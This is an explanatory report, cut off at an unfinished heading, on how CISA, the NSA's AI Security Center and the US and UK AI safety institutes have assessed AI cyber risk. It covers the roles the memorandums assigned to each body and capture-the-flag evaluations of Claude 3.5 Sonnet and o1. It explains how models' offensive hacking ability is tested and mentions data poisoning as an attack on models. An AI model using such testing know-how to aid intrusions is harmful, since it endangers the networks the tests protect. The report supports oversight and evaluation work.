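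The agencies told GAO that 90 days had been too short, and CISA officials added that there was little past data on AI in infrastructure. The template was also at fault because it left out likelihoods and the matching of remedies to risks. CISA issued a better template in August 2024, but it still did not fully cover likelihood. DHS agreed to close the remaining gaps and expected to finish by 31 March 2025, two months after the agencies' second round of assessments was due.

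### The trial of AI for finding software flaws

From late 2023 to early 2024, CISA ran its trial to learn whether security products that used AI, particularly language models, found flaws better than products without it. According to CISA's *Pilot for Artificial Intelligence Enabled Vulnerability Detection*, staff tried the products during security checks of other federal agencies' networks and in a controlled environment. They considered only products available by the end of 2023.

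CISA concluded that AI was best used to supplement existing tools, not to replace them. Analysts sometimes needed a lot of time to learn a new tool that brought negligible improvement. Some tools also behaved unpredictably, in ways that were hard to diagnose.

The order required DHS to tell the White House which flaws the trial had found and fixed. CISA's public fact sheet does not list these flaws, and it omits how many the tools found, how many they missed and how often they raised false alarms. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether "negligible" meant that AI found 1% more flaws or no more at all, and they cannot repeat the trial on newer products and compare the results.

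DHS delivered the report on 26 July 2024, 270 days after Biden signed the order. By then the newest product in the trial was nearly seven months old. AI products tested for a government report are generally out of date by the time it appears. CISA acknowledged that the tools were constantly improving and said it would keep testing them.

Two years later CISA was getting much better results from AI. Tarre (2026), in *CISA uses Anthropic AI to hunt flaws in federal code*, relayed a Reuters report that a CISA team was running Claude Mythos on the source code of federal software and had already found multiple flaws. The two results are not directly comparable, because reading source code is a different task from checking a network. Even so, by 2026 the 2024 result was a badly outdated guide to how much AI would help people find flaws.

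### Exercises with AI companies

On 13 June 2024, CISA held a four-hour tabletop exercise for more than 50 AI experts from government and industry at a Microsoft office in Reston, Virginia. In a tabletop exercise, participants talk through an imaginary emergency. CISA described it as the federal government's first such exercise with private companies on AI security incidents. Participants came from OpenAI, Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon Web Services, Palantir and several small companies that sell protection for AI systems, as well as the NSA, the FBI and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. CyberScoop (2024) reported that the British, Canadian, Australian and New Zealand cyber security agencies observed.

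The first exercise simulated a cyber incident involving an AI-enabled system. Participants practised deciding whom to tell, what to share and how to coordinate their response. A second exercise added infrastructure companies that were building AI into their operations, according to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*. Its participants tested a draft playbook for sharing information about such incidents. CISA had hoped to publish the playbook by the end of 2024.

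Like most of the roadmap, the exercises were mainly about protecting AI systems, but they also had some value for dealing with AI-enabled attacks. A company that discovers spies using its model to break into power stations needs to know which official to call, and the people who met in Reston would have had a better idea. Their four-hour discussion of an emergency produced no evidence about what a model can do.

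CISA also kept several of its smaller promises. In the same month as the roadmap, it published the *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development* with the NCSC. Harrison noted that 21 other agencies also signed the guidance. CISA had promised advice on red-teaming generative AI, which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses, and it later published a piece arguing that this fitted into established ways of testing software.

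In early 2024, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), CISA's parent department, did not check whether the tools on its list of AI uses were AI. The auditors had only one cybersecurity tool left to examine, a program for detecting personal information, and found that DHS had fully adopted four of 11 recommended practices for managing it.

### After the order was gone

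President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025 (Glover, *What You Need to Know About the Biden-Harris Executive Order on AI*). CISA had already finished its last one-off task under the order, the flaw-finding report, so the revocation had more effect on continuing work. It removed the requirement for yearly sector assessments in the month the second round was due, and ended the White House's instruction to start making the April 2024 guidelines compulsory, about a month after the deadline for doing so.

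The roadmap's planned period ended in December 2024. In September 2025, when the order was no longer in force, CISA was still presenting the roadmap online as a plan that the agency "will implement". CISA has since marked the document as archived.

By then the agency had lost many of the people who were supposed to carry it out. The White House had proposed cutting 1,083 posts for the 2026 financial year, MeriTalk reported. Roughly 1,000 employees have left, including 65 whom the government forced to transfer, according to the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive. Some reportedly went to immigration enforcement, according to Axios' *How Trump 2.0 has shaped and shrunk the top U.S. cyber agency* (2026). Both publications put the loss at more than a third of the workforce, though it is only 27% of the posts in CISA's 2025 budget, probably because the agency had not filled all of them.

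The cuts affected the parts of the roadmap that depended on relationships and expertise. The administration closed offices that managed CISA's partnerships with businesses, states and foreign allies. CISA had appointed Lisa Einstein as its first chief AI officer in 2024, CDO Magazine reported. The post became vacant in 2025 and was still vacant in May 2026, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026). In March 2026, CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, announced that the agency would hire more than 300 people, according to a letter to GAO published by Rep. Walkinshaw's office (2026).

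According to SecurityInfoWatch's *AI Has Changed the Critical Infrastructure Threat Equation*, CISA still has the legal duties it had in 2023, and the June 2026 AI order also requires it to draft a binding directive on protection against AI-enabled threats.

### What could CISA add to model testing?

CISA is poorly placed to judge whether a model hacks as well as the best human professionals. The NSA employs such people and monitors foreign ones, while CISA gets most of its classified information from other agencies. In November 2024 CISA joined the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of agencies led by the Commerce Department that tests AI models for national security risks, but the NSA was also a member.

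The most skilled attackers never target most organisations. A rural water company needs to know whether a model would enable an ordinary criminal to break into its network, which depends as much on the company's defences as on the model. CISA examines real networks and knows which devices go without updates and which alarms nobody answers, so it could help testers build realistic imitations. A dangerous model might look harmless if it were tested on a laboratory network with every update installed.

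CISA is also better able than the NSA to share test results. If the NSA keeps its results classified, the manager of Brackwell Freight will never read them, and neither will most people who run hospitals or power stations. CISA already writes for readers without security clearances. If a secret test showed that a model can exploit a certain kind of device, CISA could publicly advise replacing that device without revealing how anyone learned of the risk.

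A model under test may also discover zero-days in software that millions of people use. The NSA, like GCHQ, would then have a reason to keep some of them secret for spying. CISA's duties are purely protective, so it has a strong reason to get the flaws fixed. This is probably the best argument for including CISA in the tests, although it would need enough staff to handle the flaws, since a good model can find thousands.

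In practice, companies and other agencies would have to involve CISA early. An industry source told Axios that the cuts had made it harder for companies to know whom at the agency to share threat intelligence with. When Anthropic first gave government agencies access to Mythos in 2026, CISA was not among them.

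## The NSA's AI Security Center and its order to test models

The NSA set up its AI Security Center in 2023 to keep foreign spies from stealing American AI or tampering with it. In October 2024 President Joe Biden issued a memorandum ordering the center to test how much AI models could help people carry out cyberattacks. The NSA has never publicly confirmed that it had those tests ready on time, and Biden's successor has since cancelled the memorandum.

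### A center for protecting American AI

Gen. Paul Nakasone, then head of both the NSA and US Cyber Command, announced the AI Security Center on 28 September 2023 at the National Press Club in Washington, about five weeks before the Bletchley summit. According to Associated Press' *NSA starts AI security center with eye on China and Russia* (2023), he was due to hand over both posts to his deputy, Timothy Haugh. Nakasone did not say who would run the center, how large it would be or when it would be fully working. The center was partly a reorganisation that brought together the NSA's existing AI security work.

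The idea came from an internal study of AI that the NSA had just finished. Nakasone said the study had found a "clear need" to focus on AI security, and Defense One's *NSA to stand up AI security center* (2023) quoted his two reasons. The owners of national security systems and weapons makers were buying AI and building it into their products. Foreign adversaries were also developing their own AI, and he expected them to start looking for weaknesses in American and allied systems. The Associated Press also reported that the study had identified the theft and sabotage of AI models as a major national security challenge.

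Nakasone put the center inside the NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, the part of the agency that works with private companies, especially weapons makers, to protect them from foreign hackers. He explained that AI security "is principally a cybersecurity responsibility", according to the trade publication Breaking Defense. The location was also practical because the NSA learns from its spying which companies foreign services are trying to steal from, and the Collaboration Center already had ways of warning those companies.

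Nakasone defined AI security as protecting AI systems from "learning, doing and revealing the wrong thing". Suppose the military uses a model to find missile launchers in satellite photographs. If a spy slips altered pictures into its training data, the model may learn to ignore one kind of launcher. If the enemy paints a misleading pattern on a launcher's roof, the model may label it a bus. And if the training data included secret locations, a clever series of questions may get the model to reveal them. His definition also covered protecting AI systems from digital attacks, theft and damage.

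A model that is very good at hacking could fully meet this definition. If a criminal asks it for malware and it writes some, nobody has corrupted, deceived or stolen it. One could stretch "doing the wrong thing" to include such help, but Nakasone was talking about attacks on AI. He came closest to discussing attackers' use of AI when he was asked about deepfakes and the 2024 election, and said that his staff were making sure they understood their adversaries' techniques.

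Nakasone was mainly concerned with keeping America's lead. According to the Defense Department's report of the event, *AI Security Center to open at National Security Agency* (Clark, 2023), he warned that adversaries with a long history of stealing American intellectual property would try to "co-opt our advances in AI and corrupt our application of it". He also said the center would help develop "evaluation methodology". This was the announcement's only hint of testing, and it referred to methods of checking whether AI systems were secure.

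### What the center published

The center released its first publication, *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, on 15 April 2024 (Intelligence Community News, *NSA offers advice to strengthen AI system security*). Its co-authors were the FBI, CISA and the cyber security agencies of Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand. The publication was intended for owners of national security systems and defence companies that run AI systems built by others (NSA, 2024).

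That covers most organisations that use AI, because very few train their own models. CISA's *Joint Guidance on Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024) listed improving the "confidentiality, integrity, and availability" of AI systems among its aims. These are standard security terms for any kind of software. A system has confidentiality if outsiders cannot read its data, integrity if they cannot alter it, and availability if it works when its owner needs it. The guidance therefore treated an AI system as another valuable part of a network to be protected.

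Two weeks later, the Department of Homeland Security published guidelines for infrastructure owners that also covered attacks using AI. The NSA's guidance was narrower and written for different clients, so the two overlapped less than their timing suggests.

The center continued to focus on securing AI. Its May 2025 guidance dealt with protecting the data that organisations use to train and run AI, according to the NSA. The NSA has also published advice on using AI safely in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and turbines. In its journal *The Next Wave*, the NSA (2025) described the center as a team of specialists in cybersecurity, mathematics, AI and other fields, and as a focal point for securing AI in national security systems and the defence industry.

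Haugh, by then the NSA's director, described the center's value in similar terms at a conference in Washington in 2024. Clark's *AI Security Center Keeps DOD at Cusp of Rapidly Emerging Technology* reports that he mentioned protecting intellectual property and defending models "to ensure that they're being used properly". That phrase comes a little closer to the problem of criminals using a model for hacking. Haugh also said that the NSA was helping the government understand the risk of AI in adversaries' hands. Biden made this work part of the center's job that autumn.

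### Who was to test what

Biden signed the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (NSM-25) on 24 October 2024. His 2023 AI order had called for the memorandum but had not settled which agency would run tests that required classified information. Section 3.3 of the memorandum divided testing among agencies by subject and by whether the tests were classified.

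| Risk | Who was responsible | Kind of test | What was due | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber, biological, chemical, models acting on their own | Commerce Department, through US AISI | Unclassified | Tests of at least two frontier models before release | 180 days (22 April 2025) |
| Offensive cyber | NSA, through the AI Security Center | Classified | The ability to run rapid, systematic tests | 120 days (21 February 2025) |
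| Nuclear and radiological | Energy Department, mainly through its nuclear security agency | Classified and unclassified | The ability to run such tests, then a first evaluation of a frontier model | 120 days, then 180 days |
| Chemical and biological | Energy Department, Department of Homeland Security and US AISI | Classified | A plan for future tests, then a pilot project run by the Energy Department | 210 days (22 May 2025), then 270 days (21 July 2025) |

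US AISI, the AI Safety Institute that the Commerce Department had set up inside NIST, became the government's main contact for AI companies. It would lead voluntary, unclassified testing of frontier models before release. The tests would cover nearly every risk except nuclear risk, which the White House reserved for the Energy Department. Where appropriate, the institute would also examine risks to civil rights, such as discrimination and threats to privacy.

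The institute had 180 days to pursue tests of at least two unreleased models, if companies cooperated. The tests would cover whether a model could help with hacking or with biological or chemical weapons, behave harmfully when acting on its own, or automate the development of other dangerous models. The institute's first results came out within weeks. It also had to write guidance for developers, recommend benchmarks for skills such as programming and mathematics, and report its findings to the president at least once a year.

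Other agencies would add classified tests in the areas they knew best. The NSA would test for cyber risks, and the Energy Department, which looks after the American nuclear arsenal, would test for nuclear and radiological risks. These tests were voluntary too, so no agency could force a company to hand over a model.

The Energy Department's instructions were the most detailed. It had to build facilities for both classified and unclassified tests, create and regularly update automated tests, and give human testers a way to question models directly. It also needed technical and legal arrangements for moving a company's model into those facilities quickly and safely. It had to complete its first evaluation of a frontier model by day 180 and within 30 days of receiving the model. The department would test models as received and, where appropriate, after modifying them to bring out more of their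 ability, because a thief or a rogue employee could make similar changes.

For chemical and biological weapons, the White House asked only for a plan for future classified tests and a pilot project to provide the facilities and expertise. The planners had to consider safeguards so that nobody would mistake the tests for "offensive capability development", a requirement that helps to explain the caution. A secret government laboratory that checks whether AI can help someone make a dangerous virus may look to another country like a secret weapons programme. The White House attached no such requirement to the NSA's tests, although the NSA does develop ways of breaking into other countries' computers.

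CISA received a one-sentence instruction to continue its existing duties in applying the institute's guidance, so its role in model testing remained small.

### What the NSA had to measure

The public instructions for the NSA's tests are two sentences long. The agency had 120 days to develop the ability to perform "rapid systematic classified testing" of models' capacity to "detect, generate, and/or exacerbate offensive cyber threats". The tests would show how far AI, if misused, "could accelerate offensive cyber operations".

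The White House did not define "rapid" or "systematic", but a useful test needs to be both. If testing were slow, the developer would replace the model before testers finished, a problem CISA had just encountered in its trial of flaw-finding tools. Testers also need to give each model the same tasks under the same conditions to tell whether the newest one is more dangerous than the last.

The three verbs cover different abilities. A model that generates a threat might write an exploit for a newly found flaw, while one that exacerbates a threat might help criminals aim an existing attack at more victims. Detecting threats mainly helps defenders, so the White House was asking the NSA to measure some of AI's benefits as well as its dangers, although the second sentence mentions only misuse.

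Testing whether a model can "accelerate" hacking requires measuring uplift. Suppose the NSA builds a copy of a foreign ministry's network. Five of its hackers break in without AI in an average of 50 hours, and five others of similar skill take an average of 20 hours with a model's help. The model has made them two and a half times as fast. Counting the practice puzzles the model can solve would not reveal this speedup. Few organisations outside the NSA could run such an experiment, because few employ enough skilled hackers or know as much about the networks that spies attack.

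The same measure works badly for novices. If a novice would never get into the network alone but succeeds in 60 hours with a model, there is no unaided time to compare with the 60 hours. Yet the novice's gain may matter more to the public than the expert's, because it adds a new attacker instead of speeding up an existing one. An agency that followed the memorandum's wording closely and used its own staff as test subjects would learn more about foreign intelligence services than about gangs like the one that attacked Brackwell Freight.

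The White House worded the NSA's order to develop tests more firmly than the Energy Department's. The NSA "shall develop" its tests, while the Energy Department "shall seek to develop" them. But the NSA had fewer duties afterwards. The public instructions to the NSA did not mention modified models or require its own yearly report to the president. They also set no date for testing an actual model, so the NSA could have met its deadline without testing any company's model. It may have received further instructions in the memorandum's classified annex, which covers adversaries' use of AI among other subjects.

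The president would still have heard about the NSA's results indirectly. Every agency that tested AI for safety had to send its results to US AISI within 30 days, as far as secrecy rules allowed, and the institute's yearly report would summarise the assessments it received. If an agency concluded that a model could seriously harm public safety, the institute would normally tell the developer. This would give companies a single contact, but a warning based on secret evidence would lose detail at each step. For example, if NSA analysts found that a model had copied a technique used by a particular foreign service, the company's engineers might learn only that their model was too good at a certain kind of break-in.

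The memorandum also left agencies free to test AI systems they were considering buying. US AISI had no part in judging whether a model was suitable for national security work. An agency considering a model for its own hacking operations could therefore run much the same tests as one worried about criminals using it, but under different rules.

### The TRAINS Taskforce

US AISI announced the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce on 20 November 2024, less than four weeks after Biden signed the memorandum. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* describes it as a way of carrying out the memorandum's approach across the government. The institute chaired the group, whose first members came from four departments:

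- Defense, including the NSA and the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office
- Energy, with ten of its national laboratories
- Homeland Security, including CISA
- Health and Human Services, through the National Institutes of Health

The taskforce's members would work together to develop new tests and benchmarks, assess risks and run red-teaming exercises. Their work covered a wider range of subjects than section 3.3, including critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. CISA called itself a founding member and listed joining the taskforce among its 2024 milestones.

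A group like this was needed because the memorandum had split the work among agencies with different knowledge. The institute had relationships with AI companies, the NSA had hackers and classified information, and CISA knew what ordinary networks look like. NSA staff could, for example, help the institute design an unclassified task that resembled a real foreign operation without revealing the source of the idea. But the arrangement depended on goodwill. The institute chaired the meetings but could not see everything the NSA knew, and sharing methods does not give testers access to a company's unreleased model.

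The taskforce survived the change of president better than most of Biden's AI policy. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, President Donald Trump's commerce secretary, re-established the institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which continued to chair the taskforce. By May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part, according to an update that NIST added to the original announcement. The update does not name the new members, and the growth is hard to measure because the founding members can be counted as five departments, including Commerce, or as a larger number of separate agencies and laboratories.

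### The deadline of February 2025

The NSA's 120 days ended on 21 February 2025, a month after Trump took office. He had already revoked Biden's 2023 order, which was part of the basis for the memorandum, but he left the memorandum in place for another fifteen months, so the NSA still had to build its tests when the deadline arrived.

Neither the NSA nor the White House has publicly confirmed that the agency met it. This is weak evidence of failure, since the programme is classified and the NSA would probably have kept quiet either way.

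In May 2026 the Washington Post reported that the spy agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed over who should evaluate models. Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026) relayed this report and interpreted the administration's plans as favoring the intelligence agencies. The dispute suggests that the intelligence agencies believed they could evaluate models. It also shows that the 2024 arrangement, which made Commerce the main contact for companies, had not settled who should do so.

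The executive order that Trump signed the following month suggests that the NSA had not been running regular classified tests since February 2025. It directed the agency to "develop and maintain a classified benchmarking process" for models' cyber capabilities, as Breaking Defense (2026) reported, and the White House would have had less reason to order this if such tests already existed. But unlike the old memorandum, the order also required a threshold for deciding which models deserved special treatment, and the NSA might have had good tests without one.

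Most likely, the NSA could test some models by early 2025 but had no regular process that covered every important one. The evidence would also fit if the agency had done very little, or if it had finished all the work without disclosing it.

### The national security memorandum of June 2026

Trump replaced Biden's memorandum, NSM-25, on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) cancels NSM-25 "and associated guidance", so the division of testing in section 3.3 of NSM-25 no longer applies. Biden's memorandum had been in force for a little over nineteen months, more than sixteen of them under Trump.

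The new memorandum is mostly about getting AI into use. The White House wants soldiers and intelligence officers to have the most advanced models "without delay", from several suppliers. It also wants contracts or other safeguards to ensure that no company can switch off or degrade a system the armed forces depend on. The White House's public summary, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), presents the memorandum as a way to equip America's defenders while keeping clear lines of accountability. The privacy group EPIC disagreed, writing in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum only "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and civil liberties.

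The AI Security Center appears once, in a passage that returns it to its original purpose. The passage gave the NSA, the Department of War, the Energy Department and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days to form partnerships through the center with willing companies, to protect the companies' most advanced AI. One danger it lists is malicious distillation, in which a competitor asks a model a huge number of questions and trains a cheaper model on the answers. The competitor can copy much of the model's ability this way without breaking into the company that made it.

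Besides providing written guidance, the agencies may share intelligence about threats, attack a company's AI systems in joint exercises to find weaknesses, help vet its employees, strengthen the security of data centres and do research that companies cannot do alone. *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) focuses mainly on the call for deeper partnerships with companies and the order to guard their models and data centres from foreign adversaries. In 2023, Nakasone promised that the center would help industry understand threats to its intellectual property, but he did not offer anything as intrusive as vetting a company's staff.

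A separate passage of the memorandum also required the NSA's director and the Director of National Intelligence to submit, within 120 days (by 3 October 2026), standard methods for the "Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation" of national security AI. In defence procurement, this phrase usually means checking that a product works, meets its specification and suits its purpose. The passage is in a part of the memorandum about preparing agencies to use AI, and it does not mention misuse or attackers. A method for checking that a military chatbot gives reliable answers would meet the requirement, even if it did not measure the chatbot's hacking ability.

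The public text therefore does not replace most of section 3.3. It does not mention the Commerce Department or order tests of models for nuclear, chemical or biological risks. The executive order of the same month restored the cyber part in a different form. Agencies may have continued the other tests under their general powers or under the new memorandum's classified annex, which was due within 90 days. TRAINS could keep meeting without the old memorandum. But agencies no longer had the published list of who was responsible for which risk, with deadlines outsiders could use to judge progress.

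The center's place in the NSA is also uncertain. When the agency began its reorganisation in September 2026, Matishak reported that nobody had yet decided what would happen to the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, where Nakasone had placed the AI Security Center. The five new mission centers, including one for AI, should be fully working by January 2027. If the AI Security Center is put in the same unit as the people who use AI for spying, companies may be less willing to tell it about their weaknesses.

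### Testing by late 2026

NSA officials have said little about the models they examine. When Tim Kosiba, the deputy director, said in August 2026 that the agency wanted access to every model, he did not say whether any developer had let it see an unreleased one. DiMolfetta pointed out that "access" could mean using a model on the company's computers, running a copy on the NSA's own, or receiving one to test the security of classified networks. Only some of these arrangements would allow the kind of testing Biden had ordered, because the NSA cannot send secret questions to a company's ordinary servers.

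The NSA already had access to at least one model, according to New York Times reporting that DiMolfetta cited. The agency was using versions of Anthropic's Mythos experimentally to test the defences of American military networks, and evaluating how well it could find weaknesses in networks belonging to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. This is close to the experiment that the 2024 memorandum called for, but the NSA wanted to know how much the model could help its own side rather than its adversaries. The results would still be informative about misuse, because a model that can find a way into Russian networks could probably find a way into American ones if Russian spies used it.

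Parts of the NSA temporarily lost access to Mythos 5 during a dispute between Anthropic and the administration over export controls. A testing programme that depends on a company's cooperation can stop because of the company's dispute with another part of the government.

In December, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) described a much more active programme. It reported that the NSA examined unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slowed them down. The administration had rejected or pulled back several models, which VandeHei compared to a secret regulatory regime. The article also reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had privately warned that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. Officials asked the companies to pause that work, but VandeHei could not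 establish whether all of them did.

The companies gave these warnings to both the NSA and CAISI, so the two bodies that Biden had put in charge of testing models for hacking ability were still working on the problem two years later. But VandeHei thought only the NSA had the skill and staff to attack the best models and deal with an encryption crisis. The article also linked the agency's hidden role to Trump's choice of Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Task Force". *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) explained that the federal government now uses "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", so the name does not mean the task force deals only with machines cleverer than people.

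VandeHei named no sources for the claim about the rejected models and did not identify the models or their developers, so the report is hard to check. It also does not show when the testing began. It is equally consistent with the NSA building the capability in early 2025 and with the NSA assembling it in a hurry after Mythos appeared in April 2026.

The NSA replied two days later in a statement quoted in *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats* (Lotz, 2026). The agency denied that it was "slowing down advances in technology". It said it was working with the companies against foreign intelligence services targeting "their models, research, and people", so that the companies could develop their technology securely and at full speed. Three years earlier, Nakasone had given almost the same reason for creating the center. In the quoted statement, the agency did not say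 whether it tests unreleased models or whether the government has rejected any.

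## The first tests of hacking ability by the UK and US AI safety institutes

The NSA has kept its tests of AI models secret, but two civilian bodies published theirs. UK AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and US AISI was part of the standards agency NIST. Neither collects intelligence or carries out cyberattacks, but both had help from people at agencies that do. GCHQ's director joined UK AISI's advisory board in 2023, and NSA experts reviewed some of US AISI's test runs in late 2024.

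### The Frontier AI Taskforce

UK AISI began as the Frontier AI Taskforce, a small team inside DSIT. When its chair, Ian Hogarth, arrived in June 2023, the department employed one researcher with experience with the most advanced AI. Hogarth wanted the government to test models because otherwise AI companies would be "marking their own homework". The first danger he mentioned was that AI that could write software almost as well as people could increase cyber threats.

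In its first progress report, published on 7 September, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) named seven members of its advisory board. Three of them worked in national security:

- Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ
- Matt Collins, the deputy national security adviser for intelligence, defence and security
- Alex van Someren, the chief scientific adviser for national security

The other four were the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano, the family doctor Helen Stokes-Lampard, and Matt Clifford, who represented the prime minister in preparations for the Bletchley summit. Keast-Butler and Collins were still on the board the following May, according to UK AISI's *Fourth progress report*. Keast-Butler's seat gave the testers direct contact with GCHQ, the British agency that knows most about hacking. It does not show that GCHQ gave them secrets or designed any of their tests, since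 an adviser may only attend meetings.

The taskforce also hired Trail of Bits, an American security consultancy, to study how advanced AI might affect cybersecurity. Heidy Khlaaf, who had led the safety evaluation of OpenAI's programming model Codex, led the work. In October the taskforce signed contracts with Advai, Faculty and Gryphon Scientific. According to North East Technology Park's *Frontier AI Taskforce brings in leading technical organisations to research risks* (2023), one purpose of these contracts was to find out how AI could improve people's abilities in specialised fields, an effect known as uplift.

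Neither of the taskforce's two progress reports in 2023 mentions security clearances. Hogarth measured his team by its combined years of experience in frontier AI research, which rose from three in June to 50 in September. By 30 October the total was 150, and the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) called persuading researchers to join the government its hardest challenge. These totals don't show how many members knew anything about hacking or were cleared to read secret reports.

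Someone involved in the tests would need to read such reports. DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) argued that only governments could run tests related to national security, because these require "access to very sensitive knowledge". It did not explain whether the institute's own researchers would have this access or rely on colleagues at GCHQ.

### The Bletchley commitments and the NCSC

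In June 2023, several large AI companies promised the taskforce early access to their models. At the Bletchley summit in November, nine companies agreed to work with governments to test their next models before and after release, and the British government turned the taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute. The promises were voluntary. DSIT wrote that the institute was not a regulator, would not declare any system "safe" and would not be responsible for release decisions.

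Three months later the institute was testing unreleased models, though Hogarth (2024), in *AI Safety Institute*, did not name them or their developers. He wrote that the institute's work on misuse would concentrate on cyber offence and on chemical and biological weapons. He also disclosed that the government's discussion paper for the summit had included previously classified information, so the government had used intelligence to help make the case for testing.

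The institute's early work with the NCSC is less clear. In its 2024 annual review, the NCSC reported that it had "advanced its collaboration" with the institute, and that the partnership focused on "robust AI safety protocols" to reduce cyber harm from AI models. It did not mention any test or explain what it meant by "protocols". The NCSC also reported closer cooperation with US AISI, CISA and the NSA's AI Security Center.

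The government launched UK AISI at Bletchley nearly three months before the NCSC published its forecast that AI would "almost certainly" increase cyberattacks. However, in an article marking its first anniversary, the institute quoted that forecast and then wrote that the government "responded" by launching the institute.

### The American agreements of August 2024

On 29 August 2024, US AISI signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that let it receive each company's major new models before and after their public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute and the companies would also research together how to measure dangerous abilities and reduce the risks. US AISI planned to work closely with UK AISI when suggesting safety improvements to the companies.

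When President Biden asked for such tests in a memorandum eight weeks later, the institute had already tested one model, an improved version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet released two days before the memorandum. A test of OpenAI's o1 followed in December.

### Capture-the-flag tasks

Both institutes mainly used capture-the-flag tasks, a format borrowed from hacking competitions. The organisers hide a "flag", usually a random string of characters, in a practice system, and the competitor has to break in to read it. The flag might be in a file that only an administrator can open, on a machine whose login page has a flaw. A competitor who submits the right string has almost certainly exploited the flaw, because nobody could guess the string.

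A computer can mark these tasks by comparing the submitted string with the real one, so testers can run hundreds of attempts without reading each one. A model that writes confidently about hacking but cannot do it gets no points.

A language model produces only text, so the testers have to build an agent around it. Their software describes the task and the available tools to the model, which replies with a command. The software runs the command in a sealed environment, adds the result to the conversation and prompts the model for the next one. This continues until the model submits the flag or runs out of turns. The quality of this software affects the score.

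UK AISI's *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI* (May 2024) describes an early set of these tests. The institute let models already on the market run programs and edit files, and for harder tasks it added the specialised software that people use in hacking competitions. Many public competition tasks are teaching exercises whose solutions may be in a model's training data, so a model could score well from memory. Experts therefore wrote ten new tasks for the institute, which kept them private.

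Several models solved simple tasks meant for high-school students but struggled with harder ones, according to a copy of the results on Longterm Wiki. This was consistent with the NCSC's and the BSI's view earlier that year that AI could help with basic hacking but not with advanced work.

### The joint test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet

The two institutes jointly tested the improved Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release on 22 October 2024. They gave Anthropic their first findings before the release but published their full results four weeks after it, on 19 November.

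US AISI and UK AISI (2024) each ran their own hacking tasks. UK AISI had 47, 15 from a public competition and 32 private. Reviewers rated the skill each task required from 0 to 6. Level 1, "technical non-expert", means someone like a software engineer who knows little about security. Level 2, "apprentice", means someone with one to three years of professional security experience. Levels 3 and 4 are for practitioners and experts, and levels 5 and 6 are for states. Most tasks were at levels 1 and 2, and none were above level 4.

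US AISI used Cybench, a public set of 40 tasks from four professional-level competitions. Cybench lists how long the fastest human team took to solve each task, which ranges from two minutes to nearly 25 hours.

Both institutes gave each model ten attempts at every task and counted the task as solved if any attempt succeeded, a measure called Pass@10. This produces higher scores than a single attempt would. A model with a 10% chance of success on each independent attempt has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten (1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65). Pass@10 suits cases where an attacker can fail repeatedly without consequences, such as when studying a copy of a program at home. It overstates a model's chances against a live company, where the first failure may set off an alarm.

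The table includes the results for o1, which the institutes tested two months later. "Best other model" means the highest score among the models tested for comparison.

| Test (Pass@10) | New model | Best other model |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, UK non-expert tasks | 90% | 82% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, UK apprentice tasks | 36% | 29% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, US Cybench tasks | 32.5% | 35% |
| o1, UK non-expert tasks | 79% | 90% |
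| o1, UK apprentice tasks | 46% or 36% | 46% |
| o1, US Cybench tasks | 45% | 35% |

Some of these differences are almost meaningless because there were so few tasks. UK AISI's Claude test had only 14 apprentice tasks, so 36% is five tasks and 29% is four. On Cybench, Claude solved 13 tasks and the best other model solved 14. The human teams' times are more informative. None of the models solved any of the 16 Cybench tasks that had taken the fastest human team more than 75 minutes.

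UK AISI also gave Claude hints or corrected its mistakes on tasks it had failed, to find out how much help it needed. On a task with three flaws, Claude regularly found two but could not exploit the remaining one, even with hints. On another task, testers gave it the right strategy and part of the code, but it still could not write a working exploit. On a third task, which involved redirecting victims to a false address, it found every device on the network and made a correct plan but could not carry it out.

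These experiments show more about the model's usefulness than a plain failure does. An attacker with a year or two of experience might have been able to carry out Claude's plan, and would have saved some time. A novice would have been no more able to carry it out than the model was.

The institutes called their findings preliminary and partial, and warned against taking them as a sign that a model was safe or fit for release. They had only a short time with the model and spent much less on each task than a human expert would have cost, so they expected users to discover abilities the tests had missed. They had also tuned their software for Claude, which could make other models look worse.

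UK AISI did not test three of the nine kinds of hacking skill it had listed: social engineering, malicious code and knowledge of critical infrastructure. The test therefore provided no evidence on the NCSC's main prediction, which was about social engineering. Phishing is hard to turn into a capture-the-flag challenge, because the result depends on whether a person believes the email.

### The o1 test and the NSA's reviewers

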